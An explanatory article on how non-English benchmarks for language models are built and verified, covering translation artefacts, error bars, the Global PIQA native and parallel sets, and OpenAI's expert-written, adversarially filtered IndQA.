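# Building non-English evaluation sets: native-speaker authoring, LLM generation, translation and human verification

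## Test questions and the ways to make them in another language

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers put the questions to a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and report the share it answers correctly. LLMs work in dozens of languages, yet most of the best-known benchmarks were first written in English. Testing how well a model handles Tamil or Greek requires questions in that language. Native speakers can write them, translators or software can translate them from English, or an LLM can generate them. The method affects what the questions are about, how natural they sound and how many are faulty, and therefore also affects the score.

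### Items, scores and error bars

An item is one test question together with everything needed to score it. A short multiple-choice item might read:

> Which pepper makes the hottest sauce? (A) bell pepper (B) jalapeño (C) poblano (D) habanero. Correct answer: D.

The question is the prompt, and A, B and C are the wrong options. Each part can contain errors even before translation. The prompt may be unclear, the listed answer may be false, or a "wrong" option may also be right. Free-text items have grading criteria instead of options, and the computer program that sometimes applies them can also be faulty. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) audited IndicIFEval, a test of instruction-following in Indian languages, and found requirements that the scoring code never enforced and checks that broke on details of Unicode, the standard for encoding text.

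A right answer to a multiple-choice item scores 1 and a wrong answer 0, and accuracy is the average. A model with 80 right answers out of 100 has an accuracy of 80%. (Blind guessing among four options gives about 25%.)

Another 100 questions of the same kind would give a slightly different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of questions. The standard error then measures how far the score would typically move from one draw to the next. For items marked right or wrong it is

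SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the accuracy as a fraction and n the number of items. At 80% accuracy, p(1 − p) is 0.16. With 100 items the standard error is √0.0016 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. With 1,000 items it is √0.00016, or about 1.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so it runs from about 72% to 88% on the short test and from 77.5% to 82.5% on the long one. When two models answer the same items, Miller recommends comparing them item by item, which usually shrinks the error because models tend to find the same items hard.

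Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) showed in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this formula usually gives error bars that are much too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In the extreme case, a model that answers all of 50 items correctly gets a standard error of zero. The formula also assumes that items are independent. The 2,500 items in MGSM are not, because they are 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. On real model scores, Miller found a standard error of 1.62 points after grouping the versions of each problem, against 0.86 without grouping. Near-duplicates within one language also make the standard error too small, as the Indonesian and Sundanese case below illustrates.

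The standard error measures only the chance variation from sampling items. It doesn't include errors in the items themselves, which matter more when building non-English evaluation sets. If careless translation has made the listed answers wrong for 5% of the items, a perfect model will score around 95%, and adding more items made the same way won't change that.

The order of the models often matters more than their scores. Rank correlation measures how closely two tests agree on that order. Suppose an English test ranks model A first, B second and C third. If a Greek test gives the same order, the rank correlation is 1. With Spearman's formula, it is 0.5 if B and C change places and −1 if the whole order reverses. Three models have only six possible orders, so two tests would agree perfectly by chance one time in six. A high correlation is much stronger evidence of agreement when it comes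 from thirty models. Rank correlation also doesn't measure the level of the scores, so it would still be 1 if the Greek test gave every model 30 points less than the English one.

### Routes to a non-English item

The most direct way is for a native speaker to write the question, the answer and the wrong options. Ideally, a second speaker then tries the question without seeing the answer. Nothing passes through English, so the remaining mistakes are those any question writer can make, such as a wrong fact, an ambiguous phrase or something that is common knowledge only in the writer's home town. Native writing does not guarantee local content either. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) gives factual questions drawn from Wikipedia as an example of material that can be native and still culturally shallow. It also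 reports that only 8 of 51 multilingual benchmarks described their annotators' backgrounds, such as origin or education.

Using local exams saves much of the writing, because examiners have already composed the questions and settled the answers. Researchers collect the exams and convert them to a common format. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, 2025) describes ITALIC, an Italian benchmark of 10,000 items, all from exam materials of public bodies. Copying can introduce errors, such as a missing diagram or an answer matched to the wrong question. Answers can also become outdated, for example when a law changes. If the exam is on the public web, a model may have been trained on it.

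In human translation, a bilingual person rewrites an existing item, usually an English one, in the target language. *XCOPA* (2020), a set of cause-and-effect questions in 11 languages, used one translator per language, a native speaker fluent in English. The translator had to answer the English item first, then translate it while preserving the causal link. Answering first takes little effort and helps prevent misreading, but with a single translator, nobody else can catch mistakes in the writing.

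Cultural differences are harder to guard against. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (2022) gives the example of a sentence about jalapeño and habanero sauces. Where cooks know neither pepper, a faithful translation tests trivia instead of common sense, and replacing the peppers produces a different test item. The *XCOPA* guidelines preferred a common loanword for things absent from the target culture, such as a peach. Localisation goes further and changes names, places, units or whole questions to suit the country. *Building a European Multilingual Evaluation Dataset* (2026) describes how the European Union's translation department and master's students localised MMLU, a large English set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, into 11 European languages.

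Machine translation uses software instead of a human translator. People may then correct all, some or none of the output, and this correction is called post-editing. According to *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026), a common fault comes from translating the question and its options separately, so that they no longer fit together grammatically. Gender is a subtler problem. If a sentence has a feminine subject and only one of the possible endings has a feminine adjective, a model can choose that ending by grammar alone, whether or not it is correct. The case of twenty European languages, below, includes figures on how translation errors affect scores.

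An LLM can also write the question, the options and the answer, working from a researcher's instructions and perhaps a topic or a source text. People may or may not check the result. The model can get a fact wrong and give a wrong answer as the correct one, or write nearly the same question many times. Its text can also read like a translation even when it writes directly in the target language. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to tell translated text from original human writing, then ran them on text by Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, both older models. They found signs of translation in all five languages they studied, and stronger signs in the languages other than English. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic, advises the same caution with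 LLM-written data as with machine translation.

Many projects combine these methods. For example, a model may draft questions that a native speaker then rewrites, or professionals may translate into widely spoken languages while software translates into the rest. Combining methods can catch errors at each stage, but makes it harder to trace where each question came from.

Two surveys seem to conflict on which method is most common. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, examined 2,024 papers and found that 61.4% of the benchmarks were not translations. Human translation accounted for 13.2%, Google Translate for 8.8% and OpenAI's GPT models for 5.0%. Uppadhyay and colleagues put translation from English at 56%, native writing at 36% and partial adaptation at 8%. The difference probably comes largely from how they count. Wu and colleagues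 count papers, while Uppadhyay and colleagues count each pairing of a dataset with a language, so a project that translates one English test into 40 languages counts once in the first survey and 40 times in the second.

### XNLI, TyDi QA and the dispute over translation

The argument about translating goes back to two datasets with opposite designs. One, *XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018), tests natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote and labelled 7,500 English pairs. Professional translators then translated them into 14 other languages, including Swahili and Urdu, and the researchers reused the English labels. Translation kept the material as similar as possible across languages, whereas writers in different countries might have understood the task differently. The team also didn't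 have to train new workers for every language.

The risk was that a copied label might no longer fit after translation. In one pair, the English "standing" implied "upright", but the Chinese version said "sitting upright", which turned the implication into a contradiction. Conneau and colleagues thought such cases were rare. Bilingual annotators relabelled samples of 100 pairs and recovered the agreed label 85% of the time in English and 83% in French. The similar results are somewhat reassuring, but samples of this size have standard errors of several points, and French is a much easier test than Swahili or Urdu.

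For *TyDi QA*, Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) collected questions directly in 11 languages instead of translating them. They showed annotators the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked them to write a question that they wanted answered and that the snippet did not answer. They then searched for a Wikipedia article in the same language, and annotators marked the answer if the article contained one. One Bengali writer asked about the taste of sapodilla, a fruit that would be unlikely to come up in a set translated from English.

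Their main objection to translation was translationese, wording that shows traces of the source language and differs from what native writers produce. The linguist Martin Gellerstam described it in 1986 as a kind of fingerprint. Translators may keep English word order in Czech, where other orders would be natural, or write more formally than the original. They also tend to simplify the text and spell out what the source left implicit. Even competent human translations have these traits, and Valentini and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the traits remain after post-editing. A translated item can be accurate and grammatical but still differ from what a native speaker would write.

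*Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) tested whether this changes scores. XNLI's translators had worked on the two sentences of each pair separately, so a word common to both in English could be translated as two different words, and models of the time relied heavily on shared words. Artetxe and colleagues translated English training data into Finnish and back to make it resemble translated text. With this training, one model's average accuracy on XNLI, machine-translated into English, rose from 77.7% to 82.3%. Training on translated text brought no clear gain on 2,490 new examples that they had native speakers write in Spanish, so several points on XNLI had evidently come from training on translated text. The models were small and trained for a single task, so the size of the effect may be different for current LLMs.

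Clark and colleagues report that Arabic questions in TyDi QA share 0.26 words on average with the text around the answer, against 1.29 in XQuAD, a translated set. This is weaker evidence for an effect of translation than it looks, because the English portions, which were not translated, differ just as much (0.38 against 1.52). Much of the gap must come from TyDi QA's writers not having seen the answers.

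They acknowledged that their design does not allow scores to be compared between languages. Annotators found a passage with the answer for 76% of the Arabic questions and 24% of the Kiswahili ones, partly because the Wikipedias in the two languages differ so much. A low Kiswahili score might reflect the model, the questions, the annotators or the encyclopedia. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) makes the same criticism of INCLUDE, a more recent set of natively sourced questions.

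A parallel benchmark, which translates the same items into every language, removes that difficulty if the translations are sound. But the shared items may depend on the culture they were written for. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had annotators examine 2,850 MMLU questions for *Global MMLU* and found that 28% were culturally sensitive, meaning that they required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of those that required geographical knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. The rankings of 14 models changed more on the culturally sensitive questions than on the others. However, humanities questions made up 56% of the sensitive questions and 10% of the rest, so subject matter may explain some of the changes in ranking.

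Wu and colleagues offer more direct evidence for local items. Scores on CMMLU, a benchmark made for Chinese, correlated at 0.68 with human judgments of models, against 0.47 and 0.49 for translated tests. Smaller languages may not get the same benefit, because Chinese has an unusually large supply of its own exam material. Uppadhyay and colleagues describe a choice between breadth and validity, because the sets with the strongest local grounding cover the fewest languages.

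### Declaring how a benchmark was made

Since the route bears so heavily on what a score means, Vintar and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a European register of benchmarks should state it, using these labels:

- Original: made in the language itself, by any method other than translation.
- Machine translation: the output of software, including LLMs, even if other software revised it.
- Machine translation and human revision: software output that a person revised.
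- Human translation: people translated and revised the whole set.
- Full localisation: professional translation plus full linguistic and cultural adaptation, with unsuitable items replaced or dropped.
- Other: any other method, which the makers should specify.

The list has no label for LLM-generated items, so on a literal reading, a set that a model wrote directly in Slovenian would count as "original", just like one that Slovenian teachers wrote.

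"Human revision" is the easiest label to misread, because many teams revise only a small part of a translated set. Vintar and colleagues therefore recommend giving such sets every label that applies. For Global MMLU, for example, Singh and colleagues used Google Translate to translate about 14,000 questions into each of 41 languages. They counted a language as "community translated" once it had at least 50 human-translated samples, which is under 0.4% of the set. Volunteers actually edited 362 items per language on average, and paid professionals, who worked on Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish, edited 789. The text for ten more languages came from an existing professional translation, and 16 languages remained machine-translated. Yukhymenko and colleagues say about 20% of the machine-translated text was corrected, but that figure seems to be the share of questions sampled for cultural annotation,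 and the edit counts imply a much lower one. Singh and colleagues also released a smaller version with 400 items per language, in which people had translated or post-edited every language. At 80% accuracy, its standard error is 2 percentage points, compared with about 0.3 for the full set.

MuBench is a translated collection in 61 languages. Yukhymenko and colleagues report that human experts evaluated only 30,000 of its 3.9 million samples, in 15 of the languages.

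"Human verification" can also mean a check by people who are not native speakers. *μ²-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can be made to forget chosen information in several languages. Its checkers, who were not native speakers, ran the translations back into English through Google Translate and inspected the result. This can reveal lost meaning, but it can miss awkward wording in the target language because translation software often turns clumsy text into smooth English.

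A single label for how a whole benchmark was made is often too coarse. *EuroAlpaca* (2026) reports the source of each language version of its European instruction-following test. Native speakers or professional translators produced 10 of the versions, another 10 are localised and verified, and 30, including Irish, Icelandic and Maltese, are machine translations with some localisation.

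## Global PIQA: everyday questions written by native speakers

Having people write questions in their own language should avoid most of the problems with translation. *Global PIQA* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2025) tries this with everyday questions in 136 language varieties, contributed by more than 350 researchers. It counts dialects and scripts separately, so Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic each have their own questions, and Hindi appears in both Devanagari and Latin script.

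Global PIQA takes its format from *PIQA*, an English test from 2020. Each item gives a situation and two solutions, one right and one wrong. One question asks whether to apply eyeshadow with a cotton swab or a toothpick when there is no brush. People rarely write such things down, because everyone around them already knows. Everyday knowledge also varies much more between places than arithmetic does.

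The benchmark has two parts. The native set has 100 items per language variety, mostly written directly in the language. The parallel set has 103 questions originally in English. Google's Gemini models translated them into 131 varieties, and native speakers then corrected the translations. Most languages have both sets, so researchers can compare how the same models do on local and translated questions.

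### Volunteers and writing rules

The organisers announced the project in June 2025 as a shared task, an open call in which many research groups work on the same problem. They advertised on mailing lists, on social media and through Masakhane, a community of researchers on African languages, and wrote directly to people who had built resources for particular languages. In the call, MRL (2025), a workshop on multilingual language models, offered co-authorship of the final paper to everyone who wrote an accepted submission.

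Unlike the experts in the Indian project described below, contributors received no fee from the organisers. Chang and colleagues argue that co-authorship is a better incentive than crowd-work pay, since many contributors develop technology for their own language and want a good test of it. This is plausible, but they did not compare volunteers with paid writers. One contributor, a Javanese speaker, paid five annotators £8 an hour.

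Each group had to submit at least 100 items, and a native speaker had to check every one by hand. The right answer had to depend on the physical properties of objects and be one that an average native speaker was likely to know. The guidelines encouraged items about local foods, customs, folklore and objects, and called for two solutions that were as similar as possible, with one clearly right and the other clearly wrong but not absurd. In one of MRL's samples, a light metal cup falls off a counter and either shatters or bounces. In another, the best material for a homemade walking stick is either a discarded branch or a discarded lead pipe.

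The organisers commented on early drafts and held question-and-answer meetings. When a submission fell short, they usually worked with its authors to improve it instead of rejecting it.

### How the groups wrote

Of the 146 groups, 128 drafted their items entirely by hand, using widely varying methods. A Peruvian group adapted sentences that family and friends had spoken. An Estonian group tested its items on six LLMs and rewrote or dropped any that all six got right, so the Estonian set is harder by design than one written without that step.

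Another 16 groups began from LLM drafts. Only two of them reported how many drafts survived:

- An Indonesian group used GPT-4o and kept 14.6%, after removing near-duplicates, ambiguous items and other failures. That is about seven drafts for each item kept.
- A Japanese group kept 66 of 300 questions that ChatGPT had written from scratch, or 22.0%. It also asked ChatGPT to translate English PIQA questions and swap in Japanese details, and kept 35 of 145, or 24%.

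A Tamil group tried several leading models and called their questions "consistently inadequate". The drafts were often generic, obvious or culturally wrong, so the group wrote its items by hand or substantially rewrote the models' drafts. An Azerbaijani group gave up on LLM drafts. A Dutch group kept using them but found that the models struggled to understand the task. These were models from 2024 and 2025, and the share of drafts that survive review also depends on the prompt and on how strict the reviewers are, so current models may well do better. The two figures are still useful for planning, because they show how much reviewing a team may have to do when a model writes the drafts.

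The descriptions of individual contributions show that "written by native speakers" covers several methods, sometimes within one language.

Six groups submitted about 1,500 Tamil items. Four native speakers reviewed the largest contribution, 688 items in Sri Lankan Tamil, and all four agreed on the answer to 95% of the items. Another group read its questions aloud to parents, grandparents and younger relatives. A third group used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3 to write questions in English about particular Indian states, translated the questions into Tamil with software, and had native speakers check them.

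Ten groups supplied about 1,400 Hindi items. One native speaker wrote in English, ran the text through Google Translate and corrected the result. Another group adapted questions from English and Hindi textbooks for competitive exams and translated them into a dozen languages, including Sindhi and Nagamese.

The Greek material was smaller, at 348 items from three groups. One group began with a culturally specific object and then thought of physical properties to ask about. The other two adapted much of their material from Greek websites, theses, product brochures and official publications.

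Most of the roughly 1,400 Yoruba items came from a single community of linguists. A separate contributor translated and adapted questions from the English PIQA, and wrote directly in Yoruba only where the setting had no English counterpart. The rules excluded direct translations of PIQA, so the translated questions were presumably acceptable because they had been culturally adapted.

Under the definitions used here, some of these items are post-edited or localised rather than native-authored, which matters when someone uses the native set as the untranslated side of a comparison.

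### From 31,000 submissions to 100 items per variety

Contributors submitted about 31,000 items. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated them into English so that the organisers could inspect items in languages they did not speak. One of the lead authors, a native English speaker, then read the translations and dropped about 2,000 items, mainly logic puzzles, programming questions and very easy questions such as whether heated water becomes hot or cold. Reading the easy items also revealed two datasets in which many of the answers were the wrong way round, and the datasets' authors corrected them.

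The same person marked each item as culturally specific or not. An item counted as culturally specific if its authors had marked it so, if it described a particular holiday, tradition or saying, if the right answer probably varied by region, or if it contained a word that does not translate well into English. An item did not count just because it mentioned rice or beans.

Three filters followed. The first removed 60 items that repeated another item's prompt. The second removed about 1,600 whose two solutions differed too much in length, since some scoring methods favour shorter answers. The third removed about 1,200 that shared too much vocabulary with another item. For this filter, software split each item into tokens (words or pieces of words) and ignored tokens found in at least a quarter of that language's items, mostly words like "the". It then went through the items from longest to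 shortest and dropped any item that shared more than half of its remaining tokens with an earlier one.

This catches repeated wording better than repeated ideas. Two questions that test the same fact about clay pots in different words would both pass. The organisers also skipped any filter that would have left a language with fewer than 100 items. Hindi had well over 100, but Isoko, a Nigerian language with 107 submitted items, could lose only seven.

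Finally, the organisers sampled 100 items per variety, taking culturally specific items first and, both among these and among the rest, preferring items written without an LLM. This raised the culturally specific share from 40.8% to 59.9% and lowered the share that began as LLM drafts from 9.6% to 4.1%. All 100 items are culturally specific for Tamil, Hindi, Greek and Yoruba, while Sundanese (6%) and Canadian French (3%) have among the lowest shares.

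Chang and colleagues note that many of the items marked as cultural do not require cultural knowledge, because the answer follows from the rest of the sentence. For example, a question may name a local dish and then ask something about heat that any cook could answer. The rule about translation also uses English as its reference point, so the label partly measures distance from English. The annotator leaned towards marking an item as cultural when the machine translation was too poor to follow. The organisers repeated the annotation for 18 languages after native speakers had corrected the translations.

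After sampling, authors reviewed 126 of the 136 native sets again. They changed 7.3% of the items in the original language, with a mean edit distance (the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another) of 21.3 characters. Most of the changes were small repairs, but the Malayalam reviewers found 22 items that made no sense and replaced them. Every item had supposedly already passed a native speaker's check, so one round of checking is evidently not always enough.

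### The parallel set

Two native English speakers wrote 109 questions about object properties, time, space, counting and the uses of things, avoiding local foods and customs. They drew loosely on earlier tests and added a few hard items from the native set. Each question has four options instead of two. They wrote full questions rather than sentences for the options to complete, because unfinished sentences often translate badly. For example, if a language puts the verb first, options at the end of the sentence can't supply it.

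Gemini translated each question and each option separately because, when it received them together, it sometimes "corrected" the wrong options, which would have made the item invalid. Separate translation caused the grammatical mismatches that Yukhymenko and colleagues describe. Native speakers then checked that the translation was accurate and sounded natural, and that only the listed answer was correct.

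The correction stage introduced new mistakes. People swapped spreadsheet rows, pasted text into the wrong cells, or edited the English original to match a bad translation. The organisers found many of these mistakes by comparing edit distances. A correction that was far from its own machine translation but close to a different item's was probably in the wrong place.

Reviewers changed 48.7% of Gemini's English translations of the native set, with a mean edit distance of 26.9 characters, or 8.5% of the text. The parallel set probably needed more correction, because translating into a low-resource language is usually harder than translating into English.

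Some questions had no good translation. If a language uses one word for both "melt" and "dissolve", a question that depends on the difference can have two right answers or none. Ekpeye, another Nigerian language, lacks terms for the compass directions. The organisers cut the set to 103 questions, and to 101 for Ekpeye. Even a perfect translator would have trouble with such questions, and writers who think only in English are unlikely to anticipate them.

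### Two scores for the same language

The table gives the best model's score on each set. The models date from early 2026 and include Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Guessing gives 25% on the parallel set and 50% on the native one, so the last two columns rescale the scores to make guessing 0 and a perfect score 100. The formula is (score − chance) / (100 − chance) × 100.

| Language | Culturally specific items in native set | Parallel score | Native score | Parallel, rescaled | Native, rescaled |
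|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 100% | 98% | 97% | 97 | 94 |
| Tamil (Tamil script) | 100% | 99% | 91% | 99 | 82 |
| Greek | 100% | 98% | 90% | 97 | 80 |
| Yoruba | 100% | 93% | 90% | 91 | 80 |
| Plateau Malagasy | 91% | 95% | 76% | 93 | 52 |
| Lingala | 53% | 92% | 72% | 89 | 44 |
| Isoko | 40% | 60% | 96% | 47 | 92 |
| Urhobo | 32% | 66% | 89% | 55 | 78 |
| Idoma | 83% | 37% | 75% | 16 | 50 |
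| Ekpeye | 67% | 32% | 70% | 9 | 40 |

Lingala, spoken in Central Africa, is the clearest case of a model doing well on translated questions and badly on local ones. Its native items cover topics like preparing cassava, cooking termites and travelling by river. Chang and colleagues read gaps like this as a sign of weaker cultural knowledge, but warn that the native sets differ in difficulty. The best model understands written Lingala fairly well, since it scores 92% on the translated questions, so language alone is unlikely to explain the 72% on the native ones. Guessing doesn't explain the gap either, because the native format is easier to guess and the gap widens when scores are rescaled for chance.

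If cultural knowledge were the main cause of the gap between native and parallel scores, the gap should be widest where the native items are most cultural. It is slightly wider in those varieties. Among varieties with both sets, the native score averages 3.4 points below the parallel one in the 25 whose native items are all culturally specific, and 2.0 points below in the 24 where at most 20% are. An effect this small leaves most of Lingala's 20-point gap unexplained, especially as only about half of the Lingala items count as cultural. The test is crude, though, because the label includes so many items that need no cultural knowledge.

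Results in other languages suggest more strongly that the question sets differ in difficulty. A model that gets only 60% of the translated Isoko questions should struggle with any Isoko text, yet the best native score is 96%. Either the native items are easy to solve from a few familiar words, or something is wrong with the translations. One group wrote the native sets for both Sundanese and Batak Karo, two languages of Indonesia. The best model scores 98% on Batak Karo, where 34% of the items are cultural, but only 70% on Sundanese, where 6% are. Sundanese is also better resourced, so neither culture nor a shortage of text convincingly explains its lower score. Ambiguous items or wrong answers in the Sundanese set seem at least as likely.

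The best way to test these explanations would be to give the same items to other native speakers. This has been done for only 12 varieties, none from sub-Saharan Africa. The 15 people tested averaged 95.1%, and none scored below about 91%. The groups that measured human accuracy may also have been more careful than the others, although an independent check of the Mandarin sets gave similar results (95% and 93%). If Lingala speakers scored 95% on the Lingala items, the cultural explanation would be much stronger, whereas a score of 80% would mean that much of the gap comes from the items themselves. The current evidence supports the claim that the models are weak on these particular Lingala questions, but it doesn't measure how much they know about Lingala speakers' culture.

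### How much 100 items can show

By the formula given earlier, the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points for Lingala's native score and about 5 for the 20-point gap between its two scores, so chance in the choice of items is unlikely to explain the gap. The 8-point gaps for Greek and Tamil, with standard errors of about 3, are probably real too, though the formula is unreliable for scores this close to 100%. Yoruba's 3-point gap could easily be due to chance.

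One hundred items are too few to compare models in one language unless their scores are far apart. If one model scores 90% and another 85%, the difference has a standard error of nearly 5 points, or somewhat less if both tend to fail the same items. Averages over all languages are much more precise. In the first release, which covered 116 varieties with 11,600 items, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 91.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 89.8%, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. These averages are a little less precise than they would be with 11,600 independent items, because some varieties share questions. For example, eight forms of Arabic share one group's questions, and the Latin-script Tamil set is a transliteration of the Tamil-script one.

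The top models also have little room left to improve on Global PIQA. The best model scores at least 90% in 124 of the 136 native sets, about as well as the people who took the test. Differences in scores among these languages may reflect a few disputed answers more than the models' abilities.

The Sinhala items show how much a score can depend on the model and the testing procedure. *Sinhala Physical Common Sense Reasoning Dataset for Global PIQA* (2026), written by the items' contributors, reports that the mini version of GPT-5 scored 64.5% in a single run in its chat interface. Chang and colleagues report 95% for the best model on the final Sinhala set. Newer models, a different procedure and corrections to the items may all have contributed to the difference, but the two figures alone don't show how much each mattered.

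### Whose everyday life

Most contributors are language-technology researchers, and many are university staff, students or employees of technology companies. They are probably more educated, more urban and more comfortable in English than most speakers of their languages. Some groups tried to look beyond their own lives, for example by asking grandparents or covering village crafts. But someone who has moved to a foreign university may still write a different item about rural life than a farmer would.

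Several groups describe such limits themselves. The Sinhala dataset's two authors, both Sinhala Buddhists, acknowledge that their questions lean towards Sinhala Buddhist culture. The Albanian authors live mainly outside the Albanian-speaking area. Second-language speakers wrote the Hawaiian items, and native speakers then checked them. One of the Tagalog contributions centres on daily life in a single farming town. Chang and colleagues describe the items as snapshots from their authors that do not necessarily represent whole cultures.

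The organisers removed data from contributors at institutions on a US sanctions list because major publication venues would not otherwise review the paper.

Several groups from different regions wrote items for the larger languages, so one person's habits affect those sets less. Many of the smaller languages had a single writer. One speaker wrote all 100 Plateau Malagasy items, on which the best model scores 76%. The project has no human score for them. Some of the items the model gets wrong may depend on knowledge that most people in Madagascar share, and others on knowledge specific to one household or region.

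## Indian languages: expert-written questions and a translated test suite

Global PIQA's Hindi and Tamil questions barely distinguish strong models. OpenAI had the same problem with MMMLU, a translated version of MMLU on which the top models score similarly. *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes how OpenAI responded by having Indian specialists write IndQA, a deliberately difficult test of Indian culture and everyday life. In October 2026, NVIDIA and the Indian research lab AI4Bharat released the Indic-LLM-Eval-Suite, which relies mainly on LLMs to translate English tests. Native speakers check part of the result.

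### Questions and grading criteria from 261 experts

IndQA contains 2,278 questions in twelve languages, an average of about 190 per language. It covers the Indian languages Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu, as well as English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English common in conversation. The questions cover ten fields, including food, literature, law, religion and sport. The 261 experts who wrote and reviewed them include a Telugu screenwriter, the editor of a Kannada dictionary, a chess grandmaster and a professor of architecture who specialises in the temples of Odisha.

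OpenAI wanted difficult questions that required reasoning about the writer's own region and speciality, whereas Global PIQA required questions that an average native speaker was likely to be able to answer. A model that fails one of OpenAI's questions may therefore lack knowledge that most speakers of the language also lack. The announcement gives no scores for people, so it is hard to tell how often this happens.

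Models answer in free text. For each question, the expert also wrote an English translation, an ideal answer and a list of grading criteria. Each criterion describes something a good answer should include or avoid, and carries points according to its importance. An LLM checks the response against every criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available.

Suppose a question asks which dish a village cooks for its harvest festival and why. A response might earn 5 points for naming the dish, 3 for explaining its link to the harvest, and 2 for not confusing it with a similar dish from the neighboring state. A response that names the right dish and avoids the confusion but gives no reason scores 7 out of 10. An IndQA score of 35% therefore means that a model earned about 35% of the points on average, not that it answered 35% of the questions correctly.

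Written criteria make grading easier because the grader only has to check whether the response contains what the expert listed, which requires no knowledge of the festival. But the grader does need to read Odia or Punjabi well. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, the paper that introduces the Indic-LLM-Eval-Suite, cites an earlier study, PARIKSHA, in which agreement between human and LLM graders varied across Indian languages. OpenAI's announcement doesn't compare its grader with human graders.

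As a last step, peers reviewed the items, and the experts made corrections until everyone signed off.

### How adversarial filtering selects questions

Adversarial filtering means using models to pick out the questions that models find hard. OpenAI did it as follows:

1. An expert drafted a question.
2. OpenAI put the question to its strongest models at the time, which were GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for part of the set, GPT-5.
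3. It determined which of the responses were acceptable.
4. It kept the question if a majority of the models had failed, and otherwise discarded it.

OpenAI used models only to select IndQA's questions, not to write them, so the test avoids the poor LLM drafts that the Tamil group in Global PIQA complained about. This selection makes the test harder, as OpenAI intended, but it also puts the models that did the selecting at a disadvantage.

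To see why, imagine four equally good models, A, B, C and D. Experts draft 1,280 questions. Each model has a 75% chance of acceptably answering any question in the easier half and a 25% chance for any question in the harder half, so each would score about 50% on the full set. A, C and D serve as the selection panel, and a question stays in the test only if at least two of them fail it.

A harder question survives if all three fail (0.75³ ≈ 0.42) or exactly two fail (3 × 0.25 × 0.75² ≈ 0.42), which happens about 84% of the time. An easier question survives about 16% of the time. If the models' successes are otherwise independent, the expected result is:

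| | Drafted | Kept | A's acceptable answers | B's acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | 640 | 100 | 30 | 75 |
| Harder questions | 640 | 540 | 90 | 135 |
| Total | 1,280 | 640 | 120 (19%) | 210 (33%) |

Both scores fall because most of the remaining questions are hard, but A ends up 14 points below B even though the two are equally good. A's vote matters only when C and D disagree. In those cases, an acceptable answer from A removes the question from the test, so A loses a success, while a failure keeps the question in and counts against A. B has no vote, so its successes never remove a question.

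The gap depends on how much the models differ in which questions they answer correctly. If all four got the same questions right, A and B would both score zero on the final test. The example also assumes that A gives the same answers in the final test as during selection. LLM responses vary from run to run, so A would recover some of the lost points in a fresh run.

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves the general result that if the same answers are used for selection and scoring, a panel member never scores higher than it would have with an outside model in its seat. Li also measured the penalty on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, and found that it persisted when the panel members answered in another prompt format, so a fresh run probably doesn't remove it entirely. Giving half the seats to one line of models also put that line's other models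 at a small disadvantage, and on IndQA's panel OpenAI models held every seat.

OpenAI acknowledges that the filter may distort GPT-5's standing relative to other models and could disadvantage all OpenAI models against other companies' models.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues filtered four English datasets, using 18 models in turn as the adversary. Their algorithm trained many weak classifiers on the adversary's internal representation of each example and removed the examples that these classifiers usually got right. On MNLI, an English test of natural language inference, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of adversary, partly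 because the scores were now so close together.

Human annotators disagreed on a disproportionate number of the remaining examples. IndQA's filter works differently and its questions are open-ended, so these effects may differ in size there. Still, any filter of this kind tends to raise the share of faulty items. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts have criteria so wrong that even a perfect answer fails. The models fail all 50, so all 50 stay. If the filter removes half of the 950 sound drafts, the faulty share rises from 5% to 9.5%. Peer review should catch some of these items, but the announcement reports neither the share of drafts that survived the filter nor the number that reviewers corrected.

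### What the IndQA scores show

Adda247, an Indian exam-preparation site, lists these scores from the launch in November 2025:

| Model | IndQA score | Helped to select the questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 34.9% | For part of the set |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.3% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.7% | No |
| Grok 4 | 28.5% | No |
| o3 | 28.1% | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 20.3% | Yes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.1% | No |

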